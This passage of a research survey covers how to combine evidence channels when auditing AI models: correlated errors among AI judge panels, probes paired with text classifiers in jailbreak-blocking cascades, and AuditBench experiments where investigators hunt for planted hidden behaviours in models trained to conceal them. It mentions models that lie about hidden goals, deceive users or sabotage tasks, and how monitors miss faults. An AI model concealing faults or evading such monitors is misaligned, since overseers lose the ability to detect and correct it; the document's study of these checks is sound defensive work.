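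*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far AI judges are from that ideal. The judges were nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct.

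The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A check that doesn't assume equal correlations between pairs gave 2.16. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

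The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. If its members' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%. So an auditor who treated nine matching verdicts as almost certainly correct would have been badly overconfident.

One might object that some items are just hard, so that any set of judges would stumble on them. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty in this sense explains little of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. (Human disagreement may be a poor guide to what AI models find difficult, so a different measure of difficulty could explain more.)

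Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing judges from different developers also helped little. The mean correlation was 0.44 for pairs of models from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers.

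Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) got a better result in *SynthAVE* from a panel with a similar effective number. They gave seven models three prompts each, making 21 judges, and used them to check the labels on 12,726 synthetic product descriptions. Each judge decided whether a description supported a claim about the product, contradicted it or didn't settle it. For example, a description that mentions a "silver finish" supports the claim that the colour is silver but doesn't settle a claim about the weight.

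The mean error correlation was 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes. It was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Each family supplied only one model, so the within-family figure is the correlation between the same model's errors under different prompts. Kohli's same-company pairs were different models, which may be why family mattered less in that study.

The panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Single judges averaged 88.0%, one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%, and three different models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt.

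The panel's lead may be somewhat inflated. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original synthetic label without human review whenever the majority agreed with it, so the majority automatically counted as right on those products, which made up 88.9% of the total. Their audit of 400 such cases implies that the panel endorsed a wrong label for about 2% of all products. The best single judge would have to have been right on roughly three-quarters of these to erase the panel's lead. That seems unlikely, since judges usually side with the majority, but the true lead could well be smaller than three points.

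The two studies also differ on unanimous verdicts. An expert found nothing to correct in 100 cases where all 21 judges had agreed, while nearly one in ten of Kohli's unanimous verdicts was wrong. Many of Kohli's sentence pairs lack the definite answer that product descriptions usually have. The effective numbers, 2.2 and 2.6, are too close to reveal such a large difference in reliability. To know how reliable a unanimous verdict is, an auditor has to measure how often such verdicts are wrong on similar cases with known answers.

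Kohli's panel did not clearly beat its best judge on any of the datasets, and on one it scored 6.5 points lower. This doesn't rule out using panels, because auditors need known answers to identify the best judge. An auditor without known answers may reasonably prefer the majority verdict to guessing which judge to trust.

### Judges that err like the system they judge

A judge can also share errors with the system under test. If both make the same mistake about a fact, the judge will mark the system's wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues tested for this effect with 9 judges and 39 models, using 8,707 questions from a hard benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled each judge's. The judges then marked the free answers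 as right or wrong without an answer key.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B, as judge, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

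Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't fully remove the bias, which extended to any model that made mistakes similar to the judge's. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models they tested are now old, so the current size of either effect is uncertain. The bias is probably weaker when a judge has a record to check against, as the judge in *AgentDecept* does.

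### Asking the same model again

Asking one model several times is the easiest kind of repetition, but the repeats can be almost exact copies of the first answer. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, studied agents that issue commands to other software, such as database queries. People often estimate whether a command is correct by sampling the agent several times and checking whether it gives the same command. For one family of agents, 94–96% of the repeated commands were identical, and agreement between five samples predicted correctness only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.57–0.62 (0.5 is chance). A smaller model from outside the family, which estimated how likely each command was, given the request, scored 0.72–0.77.

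For agents whose answers varied more, agreement between samples scored 0.76–0.81, which was competitive with the second model. Repetition can expose errors that appear in only some answers, but an agent that makes the same mistake every time will look consistent.

Zhang and colleagues take three verdicts from one judge, which protects against inconsistent verdicts on a borderline case but not against a judge that consistently applies the wrong standard for what counts as misleading. Running the agent itself several times, by contrast, measures variation that the auditor wants to know about. If an agent deceives its user in one run out of ten, repeated runs can reveal how often it does so.

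### Repeating an instrument of unknown reliability

So far, we have assumed that the auditor knows each channel's error rates. Auditors often don't, and then a repeated reading can also provide evidence about the channel. Philosophers of science have debated what this implies for the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence does. The thesis is closely related to the rule about pairing unlike channels.

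Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, found exceptions. In a simplified version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability $q$, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth. The question is whether two positive reports are more convincing from one instrument or from two separate instruments with the same $q$ and $a$. The likelihood ratios are

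$$\text{two instruments: }\left(\frac{q+a(1-q)}{a(1-q)}\right)^{2}\qquad\text{one instrument: }\frac{q+a^{2}(1-q)}{a^{2}(1-q)}$$

and one instrument wins whenever $(1-a)(1-q)>\tfrac12$. Both $a$ and $q$ must therefore be below a half.

To see why, take an instrument with $q=0.2$ and $a=0.2$ and a hypothesis that starts at 5%. One positive report lowers the probability that the instrument is reliable to 6%, because it has reported something unlikely. But a randomiser would give a second positive report only one time in five, so a second one raises the probability of reliability to 24% and makes the hypothesis more probable too. A positive report from another instrument raises the probability that the first is reliable by less.

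Bovens and Hartmann also show that a second positive report from the same instrument can lower confidence in a hypothesis. This can happen when a doubtful instrument, prone to positive reports, supports one prediction of the hypothesis and then a different one. Repeated positive reports make it seem more likely that the instrument is a randomiser. The effect is strongest when the predictions are weak tests of the hypothesis.

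Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like randomisers. A researcher who calculates a correlation from misleading data and then runs the same command again will get the same result, which should reassure nobody. Claveau's other example is OPERA, a physics experiment that appeared in 2011 to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected an unknown bias in the apparatus. Using the same apparatus again would have repeated the bias, so a second matching result would probably have impressed no one.

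Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with a source that has a fixed bias and always gives the same report. A second report from that source is then certain to match the first and adds nothing. The table shows the probability of a hypothesis that starts at 5%, for a channel that the auditor distrusts and for one that the auditor trusts more:

| Positive reports | $q=0.2,\ a=0.2$ | $q=0.6,\ a=0.5$ |
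|---|---|---|
| One report | 11% | 17% |
| Two, from separate channels | 21% | 46% |
| Two, from one channel that may be a randomiser | 28% | 27% |
| Two, from one channel that may have a fixed bias | 11% | 17% |

When bias is fixed, a second reading from a different channel always gives more support than one from the same channel. Claveau then allowed two sources to be partly independent and found new exceptions, in which a little more independence gave slightly less support. They occurred only when the prior probability that a source is reliable was below 0.18. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these exceptions come from an inconsistent way of measuring partial independence, and they disappear under a simpler measure he proposes.

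Landes does not conclude that the thesis is true. Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions remain if unreliable sources behave like randomisers. Osimani and Landes also found exceptions in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), which models reliable sources as sometimes wrong and unreliable ones as biased but still able to carry some information.

Which model suits an audit depends on how a channel behaves when it is unreliable. A linear probe run twice on the same activations will give the same score, so Claveau's model fits it almost exactly. The agents that repeated 94–96% of their commands come close to that as well. Bovens and Hartmann's model fits better where an unreliable channel would give scattered results, such as an automated investigator that guesses at a model's hidden fault. If the investigator starts afresh 16 times and keeps naming the same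 unusual fault, it is probably not guessing at random, though it could still have a fixed bias towards that answer. An auditor can test for such a bias by running the investigator on models known not to have the fault.

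## When a second channel catches what the first misses

Repeating a reading helps with errors that vary between readings, but it does little about a fault that the channel misses every time. To catch that fault, an auditor needs a different channel. People usually call such a channel complementary, a word that covers at least three relations. The added channel may catch kinds of fault that the existing one tends to miss (coverage). It may distinguish situations that produce the same reading on the existing one (discrimination). Or it may show the auditor how to interpret the existing one (synergy). Each relation has an exact definition, and a channel can satisfy one without satisfying another.

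### Programs that fail together

The mathematics of coverage comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority answer is very rarely wrong.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at universities in Virginia and California. Each student wrote an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases.

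Six of the programs never failed, and the others were each right on more than 99% of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives about 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from California failed on all of them, although it failed on only 936 cases overall. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case.

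Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lay on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the programs compared numbers to only a limited number of digits.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of their 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Changing the programming language made little difference. According to Shape of Code, there were at least 424 joint failures within each of the three languages, so nearly all of the 429 cases must have caused at least two programs to fail in every language.

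The two teams disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson gave their students the same specification and thought none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it. On either account, the programmers made the same mistakes because they were working on the same problem, and keeping them apart did not prevent this.

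Extra programs can still improve reliability when they share some failures. In the 2026 experiment, single programs failed an average of 387 times per million cases, compared with 131 for majority votes among three. About 68% of the possible trios never failed. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that in the 1986 data, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, though some trios did worse than some single programs.

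Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested majority votes among five AI-written programs on 224 programming problems. Voting achieved 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

### Miss rates that vary from fault to fault

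Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, explained why separately written programs still fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, and another program is more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods, since an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

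Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to ways of finding faults, which is the form that an auditor needs. Let $m_A(i)$ be the probability that channel $A$ misses fault $i$, and $m_B(i)$ the same for channel $B$. If the channels miss any particular fault independently of each other, then for a fault picked at random

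$$P(\text{both miss})=\overline{m}_A\,\overline{m}_B+\text{Cov}(m_A,m_B)$$

A bar denotes an average over faults, weighted by how common each fault is. The covariance is positive if $A$ and $B$ tend to miss the same faults, and negative if $B$ is best at catching the faults that $A$ tends to miss.

Suppose there are two equally common faults and every channel misses half of all faults overall. The joint miss rate can still vary a great deal:

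| Pair of channels | Miss rates for fault 1 | Miss rates for fault 2 | Covariance | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spot | 10% and 10% | 90% and 90% | +0.16 | 41% |
| Uncorrelated | 10% and 50% | 90% and 50% | 0 | 25% |
| Opposite weak spots | 10% and 90% | 90% and 10% | −0.16 | 9% |

This also shows that whether two channels are independent depends on how much we specify about the fault. The channels with the same weak spot are independent once we know which fault is present, but their misses have a correlation of 0.64 if we know only that some fault is present. An auditor who argues that two channels are independent because separate teams built them may therefore be right about each specific fault and still badly underestimate how often both channels miss a fault.

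Whether opposite weak spots help depends on how the auditor combines the two channels' readings. Flagging a model when either channel flags it catches 91% of faults if the channels have opposite weak spots and 59% if they have the same one. Flagging it only when both channels do reverses the order, catching 9% of faults with opposite weak spots and 41% with the same one. Littlewood and colleagues (2001) describe a similar problem with majority votes among three programs, where mixing methods can do worse than using one method throughout.

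The weak spots also affect what a disagreement means. Suppose each channel independently flags 10% of sound models, and an alarm from one channel alone has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the other channel has the opposite weak spot and raises no alarm, the ratio is still about 4.6, because that channel usually misses the faults the first one catches. If it has the same weak spot, the ratio falls to 1, so the lack of a second alarm completely cancels the evidence from the first.

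### Checking and testing railway software

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the formula with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Two programs were each planted with eight faults, which 27 students looked for by reading the code and 36 by running tests. Either method could in principle find every fault, but the students' success depended heavily on the fault. In the second program, 81% of the code readers and 28% of the testers missed one fault, while 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed another.

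The researchers used the miss rates for each fault to calculate how many faults would remain after different combinations:

| Method | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading once | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Testing once | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Code reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if uncorrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

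Here "twice" means by two different students. One round of each method was best for both programs, and for the second program it exceeded the figure expected if miss rates were uncorrelated. The exact percentages probably wouldn't carry over to other software, because each program had only eight faults and students did the work.

In the first program the two methods had a slightly positive covariance, and mixing them still won. This can happen because repeating a method has a cost of its own. A channel's covariance with itself is its variance, which is positive whenever some faults are harder for it than others. With $E$ for the average over faults, a line of algebra gives

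$$\tfrac12\left(E[m_A^2]+E[m_B^2]\right)-E[m_A m_B]=\tfrac12\,E\!\left[(m_A-m_B)^2\right]\ge 0$$

Using each channel once is at least as good as the average of using $A$ twice and using $B$ twice, and the advantage grows as their miss rates diverge. If using $A$ twice is as good as using $B$ twice, using each once is better than either.

When one channel is much better than the other, using both can catch fewer faults than using the better one twice. If a channel has a 10% chance of missing each fault, two independent rounds of it leave 1% of faults undetected. Replacing the second round with a channel that has a 50% chance of missing each fault leaves 5%. This comparison assumes that the second round's errors are independent of the first's. That holds when a different student does the second round, but not when the same linear probe is run again on the same activations.

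An auditor who wants to use these miss rates on a new system has to guess them from similar faults, because the exact faults will be new. Littlewood and colleagues tried this by sorting the 16 faults into two classes, based on whether the code involved a particular way of labelling train routes. Code readers missed 70% of the faults that involved this labelling and 33% of the rest, while testers missed 29% and 55%. From these four numbers alone, the estimated miss rate for one round of each method was 18.8%, almost identical to the 18.9% that the full data gave for the two programs combined. The estimate for two rounds of code reading was 20.7%, well below the correct 24.4%, because averaging within a class hides the especially hard faults, which a repeated method keeps missing.

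### Telling apart situations that look the same

A miss rate measures how often a channel fails. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, instead considers which situations a channel can distinguish. Two situations belong to the same group if the channel gives the same reading for both, and the channel's partition is the division of all possible situations into these groups. No analysis of the channel's readings can distinguish two situations in the same group.

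An auditor who reads several channels has a finer partition, which Mahran calls their join. Two situations $s$ and $s'$ share a group in the join only if every channel gives them the same reading:

$$s\sim s' \quad\text{exactly when}\quad o_i(s)=o_i(s')\ \text{for every channel } i$$

Here $o_i(s)$ is channel $i$'s reading of situation $s$. Under Mahran's join criterion, a new channel adds discrimination if and only if it separates at least one pair of situations that the existing channels together do not.

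In Mahran's example, an AI judge marks worked solutions whose final answers run from 0 to 9 and whose reasoning is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible situations. The judge looks only at the final answer, so it can sort them into only ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. Longer marking instructions would not help if they still concerned only the answer. A second observer sees only whether the reasoning is valid. It has just two groups, but together the two observers distinguish all 20 situations, so a second channel can be a good addition even when it is much less detailed than the first.

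The word "together" in the criterion matters because a third channel can look new when compared with either of the first two and still add nothing to the pair. Suppose the third channel flags only valid solutions ending in 7. Its partition differs from the judge's and from the second observer's, but their two readings already determine whether it will flag.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment provides a real case, in which one denial of a hidden goal was a lie and another was honest. Adding more readers of the same transcripts would not help tell the two apart, but adding a probe that responds to the hidden difference would.

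A channel can meet the criterion by drawing a new distinction that is irrelevant to the audit. A clock meets it by separating situations by time of day, which rarely has anything to do with whether a model deceives its users. To help an auditor judge whether the model does, a channel has to separate situations in which it deceives users from situations in which it doesn't. A channel also counts as an improvement under the criterion if it separates only one pair of situations, even if those situations almost never arise.

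The theory's biggest omission is noise. Mahran assumes that the same situation always produces the same reading, and treats any random element as part of the situation, so repeated samples from one judge share its partition and add nothing. This is wrong when channels are noisy, because repetition corrects their errors. In the earlier example of two independent alarms, the second raised the probability of a fault from 30% to 77%.

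Mahran acknowledges that real perception is noisy, and an appendix to the paper shows repetition working once a model's replies are random. Suppose an evaluator sends a model two inputs that need different replies, and the model cannot tell them apart. If it gives a reply suited to the first input with probability $\lambda$, it gives one suited to the second with probability at most $1-\lambda$. The chance of passing on both is at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is never more than a quarter. If the evaluator sends both inputs $m$ times, the limit is $4^{-m}$, or under 2% after three rounds. (The paper also uses the join to bound what a model can hide through a channel it controls.)

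### Readings that are informative only together

Some channels are useful because they help the auditor interpret another channel. Suppose half of all models have a fault and, independently of that, half recognise a test. A faulty model shows the fault only if it does not recognise the test. The four cases are equally likely:

| Fault | Model recognises the test | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | No | Fault shows |
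| Present | Yes | Clean |
| Absent | No | Clean |
| Absent | Yes | Clean |

After a clean result, three cases remain and one of them has the fault, so the probability of a fault is 33%. A perfect interpretability probe for test recognition can refine this estimate. If the probe shows that the model did not recognise the test, a clean result rules out the fault. If the model did recognise it, a clean result is no evidence either way, and the probability of a fault returns to 50%. The probe alone provides no evidence about the fault, because faulty and sound models recognise the test equally often.

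Information theory can measure the gain. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability $p$ is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This uncertainty is 1 bit when $p$ is a half and 0 when the answer is certain. The information in a reading is the average amount by which it reduces the uncertainty. The test alone gives $1-\tfrac34H(\tfrac13)\approx 0.31$ bits about the fault, and the probe alone gives 0. Both together give 0.5, because they settle whether there is a fault in half of the cases. The extra 0.19 bits are synergy, information that the channels give only together.

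This probe is useful because it shows which clean test results to trust. An auditor who screened channels one at a time would reject it, since alone it performs no better than a coin toss. The formula for joint misses is also a poor guide to its value. If the auditor treated recognition as an alarm, the test and the probe would never both miss a fault, so their joint miss rate would be 0%, but the probe would also flag half of the sound models.

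This kind of gain is sensitive to errors. If the probe is right only 80% of the time, the two channels together give 0.36 bits, and the gain over the test alone falls to about a quarter of its original size. A clean test result with no sign of recognition then leaves a 17% chance of a fault instead of none.

Synergy can also account for all of the information in a pair. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, give the standard example, a quantity that is 1 when two binary readings differ and 0 when they match. Lying has a similar structure. Suppose a behavioural test records whether a model answers yes or no, and a probe reads which answer the model represents as true. If all four combinations are equally likely, neither reading alone gives any information about whether the model lied, but together they show whether it did. Zhang and colleagues'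 judge depends on a similar comparison when it checks an agent's report against the log.

### Splitting information into shared and separate parts

Williams and Beer divide the information that two readings $R_1$ and $R_2$ give about a fault $F$ into four parts. Redundant information is available from either reading, each reading may have some unique information, and the rest is synergy:

$$I(F;R_1,R_2)=\text{Red}+U_1+U_2+\text{Syn}$$

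$$I(F;R_1)=\text{Red}+U_1,\qquad I(F;R_2)=\text{Red}+U_2$$

An auditor with enough data can estimate the three quantities on the left. That leaves three equations for four unknowns, so the split needs a further definition. Subtracting the information in the two separate readings from the information in the pair gives only synergy minus redundancy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) recounts that researchers traditionally quantified the two together in a single measure of this kind. A pair can therefore appear mostly redundant even though its readings also have some synergy.

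In the recognised-test example, the equations are enough to determine the split. The probe alone gives no information, so its unique part and the redundant part must both be zero. That leaves 0.31 bits unique to the test and 0.19 bits of synergy.

In other cases the answer depends on how one defines redundancy. Williams and Beer define it as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. This definition can count information as redundant even when the sources concern unrelated facts. Suppose an auditor has two unrelated questions, whether a model deceives users and whether it leaks data. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and a separate channel answers each question perfectly. Each channel gives one bit about every combined outcome, so one bit counts as redundant.

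*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the definition of redundancy isn't fully satisfactory and proposes another. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) adds that splitting the information without getting negative amounts is surprisingly difficult even with three sources. An auditor can avoid the dispute by asking how much the total information rises when a channel is added, which doesn't depend on any definition of redundancy.

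Doing so also exposes a problem with the claim that duplication adds nothing. A second channel can be well worth having even when the two are as redundant as Williams and Beer's definition allows. Take the two channels from the earlier example, each of which flags 80% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones, with 5% of models faulty. One reading gives 0.089 bits of information about whether a model is faulty. Two independent readings give 0.155, so the second adds about three-quarters as much as the first. Because the two channels have the same error rates, the definition treats all the information in a single reading as redundant and counts the gain from the second as synergy.

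### Control measurements

A control measurement contains no information about the fault by itself, but it tracks something that disturbs another channel. Natarajan and colleagues found that a deception probe flags harmless fiction, which suggests a use for such a measurement. Suppose that deception and role-play each raise a probe's score by one point, and that each occurs independently in half of conversations. A score of 0 means no deception and a score of 2 means deception, but a score of 1 could be due to either. The probe alone therefore gives 0.5 bits of information about deception. A record of which conversations involve role-play gives none alone, but subtracting the role-play point from the score identifies deception every time, so the two together give a full bit.

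Real disturbances are rarely so easy to remove. If the correlation between the control and the noise in the main channel is $\rho$, the best linear correction leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the noise variance. That share is 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and 75% at 0.5.

A control is useful when it shares the other channel's noise but not its response to the fault, so the usual advice to avoid correlated errors is backwards for controls. Two readings with perfectly correlated noise would count as one under the effective number of votes, and an auditor who picked channels for low correlation would discard the best controls first. To find out whether a channel is a useful control, the auditor has to record both channels on cases where the fault is known to be absent and on cases where it is present.

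## Experiments that combine behavioural tests with interpretability

An auditor can combine a behavioural test with an interpretability probe by merging their scores with a formula, or by having an investigator (a person or an AI agent) interpret both. Using a formula has mostly improved results in published experiments. Results with investigators are more mixed, and investigators have often done worse when given an extra source of evidence.

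### Averaging a probe's score with a text classifier's

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest results on formulas. It describes a system at Anthropic that blocks attempts to get a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system monitors live conversations rather than auditing a model, but it uses two sources of evidence of the kinds auditors use. One is a text classifier, a separate language model that reads the conversation and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The other is a linear probe on the activations of the model taking part in the conversation.

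Each channel produces a logit, which is the logarithm of the odds that the conversation is harmful. The system takes a weighted average:

$$z=\alpha\,z_{\text{probe}}+(1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{text}}$$

Bayes' theorem gives a reason to average the two logits, because multiplying likelihood ratios amounts to adding their logarithms. If both logits are accurate and the channels are independent given whether the conversation is harmful, the unweighted average ranks conversations in the same order as the probability of harm.

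Averaging also uses the size of each score, which the "either" and "both" rules ignore beyond checking whether it passes a threshold. Logits of 4 and −1 average 1.5, which is more suspicious than two logits of 1. A "both" rule that requires each logit to be above 0 would flag only the second pair.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the combinations on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get around the safeguards. They set every classifier, single or combined, to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, so none could do better just by refusing more. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a small text classifier and beating an extra-small one. The probe and the small text classifier together did substantially better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly and took more computation.

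To find out why, the researchers compared how each channel ranked the conversations by suspicion. The probe's ranking correlated less with the small text classifier's ranking than the extra-small classifier's ranking did. Accurate channels tend to agree, and the probe was more accurate than the extra-small classifier, so we would expect a higher correlation for the probe based on accuracy alone. The lower correlation therefore suggests that the probe and the small classifier made different mistakes. These would mostly be missed attacks, since the conversations were attempted attacks. The probe also had its own weakness with false alarms, flagging harmless scientific questions more often.

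The result is more surprising given how the probe was trained. Its training conversations came from the same pool as the text classifiers', and another text classifier labelled them, so the probe could easily have learned a text classifier's mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha$ on the same conversations that they used to measure success, so their results overstate the benefit of the combination. The overstatement is probably small, because equal weights did nearly as well. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reading the model's internals. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the text classifiers were adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5. A text classifier built on a model as capable as Sonnet 4 might have added just as much as the probe did.

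### Sending only some cases to the second channel

Unlike a probe, a text classifier takes a lot of compute to run on every conversation, so Cunningham and colleagues built their production version as a cascade. The probe runs on every conversation, and only suspicious ones go on to the text classifier. In a month-long trial, about 5.5% of real traffic went on to this second stage, where the system took a weighted average of the two logits (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier). The cascade used about an eighth as much compute as an earlier one made of two text classifiers.

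It is less certain that the new cascade is harder to defeat. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the earlier cascade. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two systems also protected different models. The comparison on the fixed set of 7,000 conversations is better evidence for the pairing.

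Kramár and colleagues built a cascade at Google to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, for the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & s\le\tau_1\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{harmful} & s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

In the uncertain band, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's rather than being averaged with it. When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. One version beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The saving is well established, but the gain in accuracy is tentative because the error bars are wide and overlap, and the researchers varied the thresholds on the same test data that they report.

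A real gain from combining the probe with Flash is plausible because they did better on different kinds of attack. The probe missed 3% of attacks buried in very long inputs, and Flash missed 6%. When a conversation turned malicious only over several turns, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. But a cascade uses Flash only when the probe's result is uncertain, so Flash can't catch a malicious conversation that the probe passes with high confidence.

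A cascade can also save compute without a second source of information. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built one that uses only a single model's activations. A linear probe settles the clear cases, and more complex extensions of the same probe handle the rest. The cascade did about as well as running the full probe on every case, and used little more compute than the linear probe alone. All its stages used the same activations, so the saving came from most cases being easy.

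Head-to-head comparisons between channels are also a poor guide to whether pairing them would help. Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes and text monitors to detect sabotage by software agents. Their best probe scored 98.7% and the best monitor without access to the agent's reasoning scored 97.7%, on a scale where 50% is chance. Those scores don't show whether the two channels missed the same acts of sabotage or completely different ones.

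### Giving an investigator one extra tool

A formula for combining evidence needs two scores on the same question, but auditors often start without knowing what fault to look for. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, tests what extra sources of evidence contribute in that situation.

Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two versions learned it from sample conversations, and two from 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. Within each pair, one model had mild training in concealment, based on example replies that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other had harder training, which also penalised confessions.

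The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens before making its ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Its success rate with ordinary chat alone is the baseline. In 12 other settings, Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one additional tool, again with 16 runs per model. Some of the overall results were:

| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that named the behaviour |
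|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer already begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioural. Each gets the target model to continue an unusual piece of text, where its training in concealment may not apply. An auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results. Without this helper, the same techniques were no better than plain chat, so the gain came from making them easy to use well. Ranking sources of evidence without accounting for this would be misleading.

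Five tools used the model's internals:

- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks activations down into features that people can label, such as "government regulation".
- A **logit lens** shows which words the model is leaning towards at an intermediate layer.
- An **activation oracle** is a second model trained to describe activations in words.
- **Two steering tools** add a pattern to the activations and show the altered reply beside the normal one. One pattern came from contrasting honest and dishonest answers, and the other from openings that tend to draw out confessions.

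The steering tools are hybrids, since they intervene on the internals but the investigator reads the model's behaviour.

These tools helped on one class of model, those trained on documents and given mild concealment training, where the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. That average includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. But the best behavioural tool reached 86.6% on the same models.

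For conversation-trained models with the same mild concealment training, the internal tools made almost no difference on average. After the harder concealment training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. The conversation-trained models with the harder concealment training were the hardest to audit. On these, nine of the twelve tools, internal or otherwise, did worse than chat alone, and the best tool added only 2.1 points.

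### Faults that one channel finds and another misses

The results varied widely between faults, which the averages do not show. One model was sceptical of rules for AI, but only when asked about specific legislation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. The tool displayed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. The features helped the investigator choose what to test, but it still needed the model's answers to establish the fault, because a model may represent the topic of regulation without being biased about it.

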